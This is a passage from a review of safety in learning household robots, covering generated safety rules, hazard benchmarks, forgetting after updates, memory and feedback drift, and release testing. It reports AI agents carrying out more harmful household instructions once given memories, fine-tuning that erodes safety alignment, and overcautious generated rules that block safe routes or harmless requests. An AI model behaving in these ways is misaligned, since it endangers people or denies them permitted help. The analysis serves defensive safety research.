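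The zeros mean that the arm obeyed the rules that the system itself had generated. Brunke and colleagues separately tested whether the system generates the right rules, using more than 50 constraints with known answers. The language model found 99% of the necessary constraints, but only 60% of the ones it produced were necessary. Needless rules are safer than missing ones, but a robot with so many of them may refuse harmless requests until the family looks for a way to switch the filter off. The scenes were also static, with no child or pet moving through them.

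In 60 simulated runs, half of which steered the robot towards a hazard, CORE behaved correctly 95% of the time. A version that wrote its rules in advance, without seeing the place, prevented about one in six of the unsafe acts, and ordinary obstacle avoidance prevented none.

Ravichandran and colleagues then put CORE on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. They ran three safe and three unsafe tasks five times each, and 26 of the 30 runs succeeded. In one failure, the vision-language model produced a rule so cautious that it blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system did not recognise an object correctly or put the unsafe region in the wrong place. The barrier function enforced every correctly placed boundary. That is encouraging, but zero failures in 30 runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to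 about 10%.

Speed was another weakness. The best of the five vision-language models they compared took 4.1 seconds per image and identified the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of cases. At its walking speed of 1.4 m/s, NEO would cover 5.7 m in that time. In some of the simulated failures, the model named the hazard too late to keep the robot out, so a delay in solving the first of Tsai and colleagues' problems led to the last. Ravichandran and colleagues calculated that at least 90% of journeys would be safe if their estimate of the model's error rate held. Even then, a robot that made 50 trips a day through a family's home could have up to five unsafe ones.

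### How well models recognise danger

A filter can enforce a rule about pills only if some model recognises that the pills are dangerous. Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that draws on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity, and predict the effect of an action such as telling the grandmother. The benchmark contains 319 written cases, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with a limit on what the robot may do.

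In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written cases. The top models scored only 74% on the effects of actions, which matter more to a robot choosing what to do next. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. When asked to point to objects that the robot could handle within its limits, models chose objects that broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

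Newer models do much better on related tests. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post, lists results from Google's July 2026 launch of Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks while a separate policy controls its movements. The model followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for its predecessor from April. It scored 93.0% on a test of detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1%. Google did not present these as ASIMOV-2.0 scores, so they should not be compared directly with the 2025 results.

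In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced the latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, as part of the same launch. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that exceed the robot's limits, triggers a stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, holds back tasks that the robot's policy is unlikely to manage, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear. This is closer to what Tsai and colleagues want, because it rewards a robot for safely declining or pausing a task. Utomo notes that Google published the scores in a separate safety report rather than in the launch post.

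A 93% detection rate means the model misses a nearby person 7 times in 100, and Google does not offer it as a safety device. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars using the model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's earlier page on its robot models, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, described stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

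Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model finds the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for checking whether a chore is finished, but an extra second of pouring can overfill a cup.

Some hazards do not show up on camera. A hot glass can look like a cold one, so a robot that serves hot drinks probably needs a temperature sensor, however good its language model is. Tsai and colleagues point out that policies in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, receive only colour images, depth and the robot's own joint positions. Benchmarks are moving beyond single pictures. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine 1,092 tasks based on a single moment with 540 that follow a sequence of events, because they consider yes-or-no judgements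 a poor test of whether a model understands a hazard.

### Testing with a child-sized dummy

Tsai and colleagues present the lamp, the painted cloth and an overfilled container that sloshes when the robot stops as thought experiments, and they report no experiments of their own. Other researchers' results support parts of the argument. CORE put unsafe regions in the wrong place, and the Franka arm spilled water by stopping too sharply. The evidence on lost history is weaker, since the work they cite mostly describes ways to help robots remember. They also don't estimate how often any of these failures would occur in a real home.

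One proposed test keeps a lamp and a pitcher in place and changes only the path of the cord. Another measures how much washable paint a cloth leaves on white fabric after an interrupted rinse. The proposed tests of stopping use water and a padded moving obstacle, with different loads, floor surfaces and clearances.

Using a dummy the size of a three-year-old would let such a test account for a child's height and reach. A tray can hide a small child standing below it from the robot's cameras, and a spill that would wet an adult's sleeve can land on the child's face. A laboratory could furnish a kitchen, move the dummy through it on a motorised base, and give the robot ordinary chores with lukewarm dyed water, a blunt knife and an empty pill case. It would record how much dye reached the dummy and whether the robot left the knife or pill case within a child's reach, including after an interrupted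 or refused task. It would also count completed chores, since a robot that refused everything would otherwise pass.

The number of runs matters as much as the props. If a robot completed 300 varied runs without a failure, the tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below 1%. At five minutes a run, this would take 25 hours, a modest amount of testing for a product that sells for $20,000. Spilled dye does not measure burns, though, and Tsai and colleagues warn against treating such stand-ins as direct evidence of injury. A dummy also won't drag a chair to the counter to reach a knife, so the test's definition of "within reach" has to include places a three-year-old can climb to.

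## How learning in a home can make behaviour less safe

A robot that passes the dummy test in a laboratory kitchen may behave differently a year later. An update may have changed its weights θ, its memory *m* may have filled during daily use, or the household may have changed. *Drift* is a gradual change in behaviour away from what the maker tested. These causes of drift act at different speeds and leave different signs.

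### Forgetting after new training

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills or safeguards when a neural network trains on new data. It happens because the same weights support many behaviours at once. Most vision-language-action models learn by copying demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. In Li, Yin and colleagues' *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, the training objective is, in slightly simplified form,

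L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, g; θ) ]

Here E is the average over the demonstrations, and the loss L falls as the policy gives a higher probability to each demonstrated action. If the new demonstrations show only laundry, pausing beside a toddler does not lower the loss. Training changes any weight that improves the folding, including weights the pause depends on.

Researchers measure forgetting by scoring an old task before and after the new training. If c(j, k) is the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to k, the *backward transfer* over K tasks is

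BWT = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [c(j, K) − c(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to K − 1

A negative value means that the robot has become worse at what it learned earlier.

Learning new tasks can severely reduce a real robot arm's performance on earlier ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained the model π0.5 on five one-armed tasks in turn, with 500 demonstrations of each. At the end, it scored 85 out of 100 on the last task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second. Its average was 31.4, compared with 86.9 for models trained on one task each. Backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after later training, was −81 points, and it was −68.6 in a series of two-armed tasks. The tasks did not include safeguards, but a safeguard that exists only in the model's weights has no special protection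 from this kind of forgetting.

The sign of forgetting is that, after an update, the robot suddenly gets worse at something it used to do reliably. A family would soon notice that the robot could no longer fold towels, but they might not notice that it had stopped waiting for a toddler to move away until the next time a toddler was in the way.

### A rising average can hide a lost safeguard

Suppose a maker tests a robot on 10,000 drink deliveries, 100 of them with a toddler nearby. In each test, the robot succeeds by waiting if a toddler is nearby and by delivering the drink otherwise.

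| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deliveries (9,900) | 7,920 succeed (80%) | 8,910 succeed (90%) |
| Toddler nearby (100) | 98 succeed | 40 succeed |
| Overall success | 80.2% | 89.5% |

The overall success rate rises by more than nine points, while the number of unsafe runs rises from 2 to 60. Even if the robot never waited again, its overall success rate would still be 89.1%. Losing the right behaviour in a situation that makes up 1% of the test can lower the average by at most one point.

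Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, found a similar result in a small simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained agents on one layout, then moved the holes and trained them further. All the agents mastered the new layout. Back on the old one, they still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where a wrong move was possible. But one wrong move on the usual route is enough for a fall, and nine agents in ten fell through the ice, while the tenth never reached the goal.

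### Elastic weight consolidation, replay and add-on modules

*Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ measures how important the weight was. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, estimate the importance from N samples of the old task:

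Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [∂ log p(yₙ | xₙ; θ*) / ∂θᵢ]²

Here xₙ is an input and yₙ is the network's output. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probability of that output.

A single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose the new task alone would pull it from θ* to θ′, with a loss of ½(θ − θ′)². Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

θ − θ* = (θ′ − θ*) / (1 + λF)

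With λ = 1 and F = 9, the weight moves only 10% of the way to θ′. But F is an average over samples. If the weight matters just as much in the one sample in a thousand that contains a toddler, and not at all in the rest, F drops to 0.009 and the weight moves 99% of the way. EWC therefore protects common behaviour but leaves rare safeguards almost free to change, unless engineers add samples where those safeguards are needed.

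*Replay* mixes recordings of old tasks into the training data for new ones. It worked far better than EWC in simulated tests reported in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). The table shows the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points. A negative number means the success rate rose.

| Model and task set | New data only | EWC | Replay |
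|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, LIBERO-Object | 70 | 61 | −1 |
| Pi0, LIBERO-10 | 56 | 54 | −7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 75 | 77 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 76 | 73 | 8 |

The resistance to forgetting in the paper's title appears only when the models also train on old data. When 2% of the old data was replayed, the large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. The large models' knowledge had not disappeared entirely, since they recovered old skills after a few steps of retraining, but a maker would have to notice the loss to benefit from this.

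Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations underestimate forgetting because the tasks are similar to one another and may already appear in the models' pretraining data. Replay still worked on their real arms, raising the final average on the one-armed tasks from 31.4 to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the recordings, about ten runs per task, was enough to prevent net forgetting. But when only one training batch in twenty came from old data, backward transfer fell to −21 points. Replay was also much weaker in *ACCRUE* (2026), where a newer GR00T model lost 34 points with replay and about 3 with the paper's own reinforcement learning method.

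A small replay store has a weakness similar to EWC's. If 5 of 500 recorded runs show the robot waiting for a toddler, ten runs chosen at random have about a 90% chance of including none of those five. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) acknowledges that limited replay may omit "rare or safety-critical states", even though its method kept average forgetting below 5% in simulation. Replay also requires a household robot to keep old footage of people's homes.

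The third remedy trains a small add-on module and freezes the original network. In the common version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a frozen table of weights W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are thin matrices whose product is the same size as W₀. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of B and A is 32, training adjusts only 1.6% as many numbers as W₀ contains.

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train a large pretrained model on sets of simulated tasks. The training was on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and training strengthens the attempts that succeed. Average forgetting was one percentage point or less, without replay. With EWC, the model also forgot little but learned less, reaching 66% success on one set of tasks where LoRA alone reached 81%. Forgetting rose significantly when Hu and colleagues removed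 the pretraining, LoRA or the on-policy learning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that on-policy learning reduces forgetting because a robot that learns from its own attempts starts from actions it already tends to take, so its policy changes less. They measure this change on the new task by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between two sets of probabilities, between the old and new policies. This distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models, and reinforcement learning also forgot less than copying in their one simulated robot task. This matters for household robots because fleet learning from teleoperation is a form of copying. The distance is an incomplete safety warning because, if no toddler appears in the new data, it does not directly measure how the robot's behaviour around toddlers has changed.

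Another option is to keep each skill in a separate module, so that learning a new skill leaves the old ones intact. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a skill library of this kind, with a controller that picks the skill to use. The robot can then become unsafe if the controller picks the wrong module. For example, if it loads the "tidy the table" module while a child is under the table, the robot may not use the cautious behaviour stored in another module.

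### Keeping skills without keeping safety

Remedies for forgetting mostly aim to preserve task success, but a robot can succeed at a task and still act unsafely. Coursey and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to do everyday tasks without tipping a coffee mug. Adding elastic weight consolidation to ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting score from 0.44 to 0.37 and left success almost unchanged, at 88%. The total penalty for tipping the mug was 16% higher, although results varied so much between runs that the increase may be chance. A version that also subtracted mug violations from the reward cut the penalties to less than a quarter, but its success rate was only 14%.

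In the icy grid, EWC raised the number of agents that avoided the holes on the old layout from one in ten to six, but only three reached the goal. Anisimov and colleagues replaced EWC's soft penalty on weight changes with a hard limit, which kept all ten agents out of the holes and got nine to the goal. They calculated a range for each weight so that any combination of values within those ranges was provably safe on the old layout. After every training step, they moved any weight that had left its range back into it. All ten agents also mastered the new layout. The method needs a complete list of situations and the unsafe moves in each, which is feasible for a 16-square grid but not for a kitchen.

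Training a robot to stop doing something dangerous can also make it forget tasks it should still do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, taught a simulated arm to hold still when given a forbidden task. Training on the "hold" response alone reduced success on two sets of permitted tasks from 99% and 94% to zero. Mixing in demonstrations of the permitted tasks kept success at 97% and 93%. The researchers also found that some models trained with other methods did not switch on a forbidden stove from the starting position, but did so every time they took over halfway through the task. A maker that tested only from the starting position would have missed this failure.

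When a robot's policy forgets something it learned earlier, its safety filter does not, but the filter often relies on learned software to recognise hazards. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, points out that an update can change the internal features a failure detector uses, so engineers have to recalibrate the detector too.

### When the home changes

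A robot can become unsafe when a baby in the home starts to crawl, even if the robot's weights haven't changed. The robot may have learned to expect people who are tall, upright and easy to see over objects such as a laundry basket. The risk rises within days, as the baby begins to reach the places where the robot walks and puts things down. The early signs are near misses and more frequent interventions by the safety filter, often in one room or at one time of day.

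Adapting to the change can itself be risky. In the mug experiment, one algorithm designed to respect safety limits tipped the mug far more often just after its task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. Violations rose again when the robot later returned to the button task, which it had already practised. These changes were simulated and abrupt, while a baby's progress is more gradual, but the arrival of a new baby is still a bad time for a robot to learn by trial and error.

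Going back to earlier software does not help when the robot or the home has changed. Zhou and colleagues note that an older policy cannot undo a worn joint, a more slippery floor or the fact that a baby has started to crawl.

### Memories that go out of date or encourage action

A robot can keep relying on a stored fact after it stops being true. If the robot learned in March that a low shelf was out of the baby's reach, relying on that memory in June is dangerous because the baby may now be able to reach it. The robot's behaviour stays the same when a fact becomes outdated, so the best sign is a conflict between its memory and what its cameras now show. A designer can attach a date and a source to each safety-related memory and make the robot check it again before relying on it. Facts about what a small child can reach or open should expire within weeks.

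Even accurate memories of harmless chores can weaken safety. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven language models a memory of harmless tasks in a simulated household. The system retrieved up to three relevant entries at each step, and the models' weights never changed. They then gave the agents harmful household instructions that were not in memory. The share that the agents carried out rose for every model:

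| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The memories contained examples of how to get things done, such as lighting something, but few examples of when to decline. Longer prompts did not cause the problem, since neutral text of the same length left the rates close to their starting points. Adding records of refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

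Part of the increase may reflect greater competence. Zhao and colleagues attributed 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, to memories that helped the agent format its commands correctly, which suggests that formatting errors had been part of what kept those agents safe. The experiment involved no physical robot, and newer models are now available. Still, NEO and similar products combine a language model with a growing memory, so their makers have good reason to repeat the experiment.

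Memory can also cause sudden changes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found in tests of language-model agents that a specific incident in memory could trigger unsafe behaviour, whereas retraining a model eroded safety more gradually. For a family, the sign would be a change in the robot's behaviour after one memorable event, without an update.

### Learning from the robot's own results

A feedback loop begins when a robot's actions determine the data it learns from. Suppose a robot carries drinks either slowly or quickly, and its maker retrains it every week to copy the runs that families approved. Families approve 95% of the quick runs and 80% of the slow ones. If training reproduces the approved mix exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a quick run by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. A robot that starts with 10% quick runs reaches 38% after ten weeks, even though nobody asked it to go faster.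 By the same process, a companion robot rewarded for long conversations can learn to hold a child's attention.

Stored feedback can also make a robot's behaviour less safe without retraining. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store well-rated interactions and retrieve them when a similar request arrives. A robot that was thanked for bringing a grandmother her tablets might follow that precedent and bring medicine to a five-year-old who asks for "my tablets".

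Poor records make such loops harder to see. If an operator or a safety filter prevents a spill but the log shows only a successful delivery, the next round of training uses the run as a good example. Zhou and colleagues therefore want logs to record both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. A rising number of corrections is then an early sign of drift, provided engineers do not raise the alarm threshold to make the number fall.

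### Copying unsafe habits

People sometimes do housework unsafely, such as by leaving pan handles over the edge of the stove or pills on the counter. A robot trained by behaviour cloning can learn these habits because its loss measures only how closely it matches the demonstrations, not whether its actions could cause harm. If 5% of otherwise similar demonstrations end with a knife at the edge of the worktop, the policy that fits them best puts the knife there 5% of the time. In fleet learning, one operator's habit can reach every home in the next update. Engineers can recognise this problem when the same small fault appears in many unconnected homes, but they can trace it only if the training records show who gave each demonstration.

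Learning from bad examples can make a model's behaviour worse on unrelated tasks. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated pictures and had another model score the worst of three answers for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 1.4 to 71. It was 39 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. The paper reports an identical score and margin of error for a separate experiment with a smaller add-on module, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Further training on harmless answers reduced the damage but did not remove it.

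The result may not apply directly to what a home robot learns about pan handles, because the training data were deliberately vile and the model answered questions instead of moving a robot. Still, it gives makers a reason to test an update on much more than the chore it was meant to improve.

### Praise, corrections and instructions from a child

A robotic pet that learns from praise and correction, as Menik and Jayalath envisage, may get most of both from a child. If it counts every signal equally, 30 claps for dropping a spoon outweigh five corrections from a parent, and its behaviour changes over days of play. The change may first appear when the child is in the room, and anyone checking the log would trace it to the child's feedback.

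An instruction can make behaviour less safe faster. If a four-year-old says "always open the gate when I ask" and the robot saves this as a household preference, the rule still applies after the child has gone to bed. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents with memory, contaminated memories and biased user feedback both made agents less safe. Those users were not children, but the robot in this example has the same weakness as the agents, which accepted feedback without establishing whether the user was a reliable judge of safety.

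A workable requirement would let a child direct the robot within its existing limits but not save an instruction that loosens any of them. The robot would need to recognise who is speaking, and it will sometimes be wrong. When unsure, it should apply the same restriction as it would to a child. This would be a minor inconvenience for adults, who can confirm a lasting change in the app.

### Small losses over many updates

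A loss too small to notice in one update can become serious when it repeats. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safety compliance with each update. After 50 updates, it retains 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its original compliance. Weave's robots receive a new model every week, so 50 updates would take them about a year. The 60% figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that no update restores what an earlier one lost.

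Zhou and colleagues give a more cautious calculation. If the probability of a physical safety violation in period k is at most δₖ, then

P(at least one violation in K periods) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If a maker could show that the risk was at most 0.1% in each week, this would establish only that the risk over a year was at most 5.2%. Adding the weekly limits is valid even if the failures have a common cause. But each δₖ must describe the robot as it is in that week, so a test of the first model is not reliable evidence about the fiftieth.

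### The case for letting robots learn

In an unusual home, a robot that never learns could be more dangerous than one that does, even though selling such a robot would be the simplest way to prevent most of these problems. A robot built for typical families may not know that a breathing tube runs across the bedroom floor, that a disabled teenager often lies on the carpet, or that a blind parent needs the knives in the same place every time. If it cannot store these facts, the family has to supervise it constantly. The icy grid is a simple example of a fixed policy's limits, since agents with no further training never reached the goal after the holes moved.

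There is also evidence that a robot can keep learning without losing its safeguards or becoming less safe over time. Replaying old training data reduced forgetting on real robot arms, and Hu and colleagues found almost no forgetting in simulation even without replay. Zhou and colleagues cite robot experiments in which a penalty on changing important weights reduced forgetting while average safety violations stayed under control, though an average can hide a rare failure.

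It is probably better to make some kinds of learning easier than others. A robot could accept a new restriction immediately, such as "never put anything on the stairs", while a change that relaxes a limit or alters the model's weights would wait for an adult's approval or the maker's tests. Restrictions can also cause harm. A robot that has learned to stay out of a grandfather's bedroom may fail to bring his medicine, so the family needs a plain list of what the robot has learned and a way to delete entries.

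## Testing and releasing changes to a robot already in use

A company that updates a robot after sale has to decide each time whether the new version is safe enough to send to people's homes. Suppose the company retrains its robot to carry drinks faster. A careful company would put the change through several checks, because each catches some faults and misses others.

### From a proposed change to every home

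Before training starts, the maker sets limits such as caps on motor torque and on speed near people. These limits belong in separate software or electronics that the training system cannot modify. If the retrained policy commands a fast arm swing beside a child, the speed cap slows it down. But these caps do not prevent other hazards, such as hot tea left on a low table.

The maker also declares which behaviors can adapt and within what limits. A family might be able to set the carrying speed between 0.3 and 0.8 m/s, choose where cups go and add no-go areas, but change nothing else about how the robot handles drinks. The maker can then test the extremes before sale. Combinations are harder to cover, since ten on-off preferences produce 1,024 variants. Carrying cups without lids and taking the shortest route may each be acceptable alone but unsafe together if that route crosses the playroom.

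Each retrained policy then goes through the same tests, with the same toddler dummy, dyed water and interrupted chores. Each safety behaviour needs its own pass mark, because an average score can hide the loss of one safeguard. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a proposed release check for robots that grasp objects, requires a policy to meet all five of its thresholds, including zero collisions, at least 92% successful grasps and at most 3% dropped objects.

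Rerunning the same tests after each change catches the loss of known safeguards but misses hazards that nobody thought to include. The tests also become less reliable if developers keep submitting new models until one passes. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate models that each fail in 1% of runs, and requires 300 runs without a failure. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of them passes is 63%. The maker should therefore record every attempt and keep some tests hidden from the developers.

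The next step is a trial in which the new policy runs without controlling the robot, often called shadow mode. The new policy receives live sensor data in real homes and computes movements, while the old policy still controls the motors. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, treats releasing new weights and activating them on a robot as separate events, and a shadow trial depends on that separation. Engineers look for moments when the policies disagree, such as when the old policy makes the robot wait for a child and the new one would not. Shadow mode is limited because a robot's actions change what it senses next. If the new policy would have tipped a mug, the cameras never show the spill or how the robot would have responded.

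In a staged release, the maker installs the new version on robots in a few homes first, then in more. If the new version injured someone once every 1,000 hours, sending it to 10,000 robots that run four hours a day would cause about 40 injuries on the first day. With 100 robots, there would be one injury every two or three days, and the maker could stop the release before it reached more homes. However, rare faults will often not appear in a small first group, and the volunteers may have no children. Homes with a crawling baby should join last, which means the maker will have no real-world evidence about babies until the final stage.

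Monitoring continues for as long as the version is in use. The maker can track how often the safety filter intervenes, how often operators take over and how hard the robot presses on things. These trends can reveal a slow decline that incident reports miss. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, notes that the US database of medical-device incidents cannot capture gradual degradation, because it is not a reportable event. Monitoring still misses hazards that the robot does not recognise. If the robot tidies a table but leaves a pill within a child's reach, the log may record only that the table is tidy.

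Rolling back to the previous version can end a bad update quickly if each robot keeps a copy of the old software and can switch to it while docked. But the robot's memory may have changed since the update, and nobody has tested the old weights with the new memory. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory avoids this problem but erases anything the family has taught the robot since then, including new restrictions.

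A version record helps the maker trace the cause of an accident. For each action near a person, it should show which weights, safety filter and memory the robot was using, and whether the policy, the filter or a remote operator determined the movement. Without it, a maker investigating a scald that happened on Tuesday may not know whether the robot had installed Monday's update. A version number alone is not enough, because two robots with the same software can have different memories.

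### How many hours without harm are enough

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Small experiments therefore prove little. The exact formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without failure and 5.8% after 50. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests automatically generated robot policies, uses a related two-sided method that gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for the true success rate after ten successes in ten trials.

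The same reasoning applies to hours of use. If harmful contacts occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the upper bound on λ is about 3/T. To show fewer than one harmful contact per 10,000 hours, a maker needs about 30,000 hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots running four hours a day would accumulate those hours in seven and a half days.

One harmful contact during that time raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours, or 12 days. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for rating learned policies, gives the general formula for any number of failures. It also distinguishes the confidence level, which describes uncertainty in the estimate, from the failure rate people are willing to accept. At one per 10,000 hours, 10,000 robots running four hours a day would cause 1,460 harmful contacts a year. To show a rate below one per million hours, the fleet of 1,000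 would need more than two years.

The week-long figure is also optimistic because it assumes that someone notices and reports every harmful contact. If families report only half, the maker needs twice as many hours. The figure also treats all hours as equally informative. If a toddler is near the robot 5% of the time, only 1,500 of the 30,000 hours have a toddler nearby. For those hours, the upper bound on the rate is one harmful contact per 500 hours.

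More hours of testing in the same home add less evidence than the same hours in different homes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, similarly says that when testing a robot on objects it has not met before, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. If a certain kind of staircase makes a robot fall, another month of testing in a home without stairs will not reveal it. Even after a fault-free trial in 1,000 randomly chosen homes, up to 0.3% of homes could still have a feature that causes failure.

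### Why the count restarts

Hours without harm are evidence about the version that ran them. Suppose the old version ran for 29,000 hours and its replacement for 1,000, both without a harmful contact. The upper bound on the new version's rate of harmful contact is one per 333 hours, even though the combined 30,000 hours seem to meet the target. The old hours would count in full only if the update could not have made harmful contact more likely, which is hard to assume because of catastrophic forgetting.

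A change is material if it could affect the behaviour that the count measures. New policy weights qualify, but a new colour scheme in the app does not. Some evidence from before a change can still be used, such as tests of a torque cap if the cap, the motors and the electronics stay the same.

Frequent updates limit how many hours each version runs. A fleet of 1,000 robots running four hours a day accumulates 28,000 hours in a week. If the maker releases a new model every week, as Weave does, each version is replaced just before it reaches 30,000 hours. A larger fleet would solve this, as would less frequent changes to the parts of the policy that affect safety.

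A robot adapted to one family is harder to test. It would need more than 20 years to complete 30,000 hours alone, and the fleet's record is not enough to show that it is safe. Suppose 999 robots never hurt anyone, but one has learned habits that cause a harmful contact every 50 hours on average. When the fleet reaches 30,000 hours, each robot has run for only 30. There is a 55% chance that the dangerous robot has not yet hurt anyone, in which case the fleet's record would show no harmful contacts. The family living with that robot could still expect one every 12 or 13 days.

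Pooling results assumes that the cases are interchangeable for the purpose of the estimate. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory for robot policies, acknowledges this assumption when it combines results from different tasks. The assumption fails for a robot with unusual memories. The bounded range helps because the maker can test the most dangerous permitted settings in advance. For larger adaptations, a laboratory could load a copy of the family's memory into another robot and repeat the safety tests, though this would cost money and expose private information. Simulation would be cheaper, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses the high cost of real trials, but a simulated kitchen may leave out the feature that makes a home unusual.

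### A precedent from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for medical devices that change after sale. Its rules assume that a device will stay largely the same after approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Significant changes generally require a new submission. A 2022 law lets makers seek approval in advance for a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them.

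Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new submission for each one.

Under the FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance, the maker should state how often it expects to make changes, whether software will install them automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between sites. It should also set pass marks in advance and compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, so that small losses don't add up. *ROBOGATE*, for example, allows a policy to miss up to 1.2 times as many grasps as a baseline. If a maker reset the baseline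 after each update, the rate of missed grasps could rise sixfold over ten updates that all passed.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is alarm software for intensive care. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects patient instability within a set margin of the original's performance. If the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to market it for that use, because the plan did not cover it. Similarly, the maker of a skin-lesion tool for doctors could not use its plan to release a version for patients. Even a planned change can fall outside the plan if the maker does not follow the declared test method. The FDA can act against makers that break their plans, including by seizing products.

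Makers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original on a locked test set, with no patient appearing in both the training and test data. But Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an approved plan.

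### Would such a plan suit a household robot?

The main advantage of these plans is that the maker would have to set its pass marks before seeing the results. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, recommends them for surgical technologies that learn from use, where the physical risks are greater than in image analysis.

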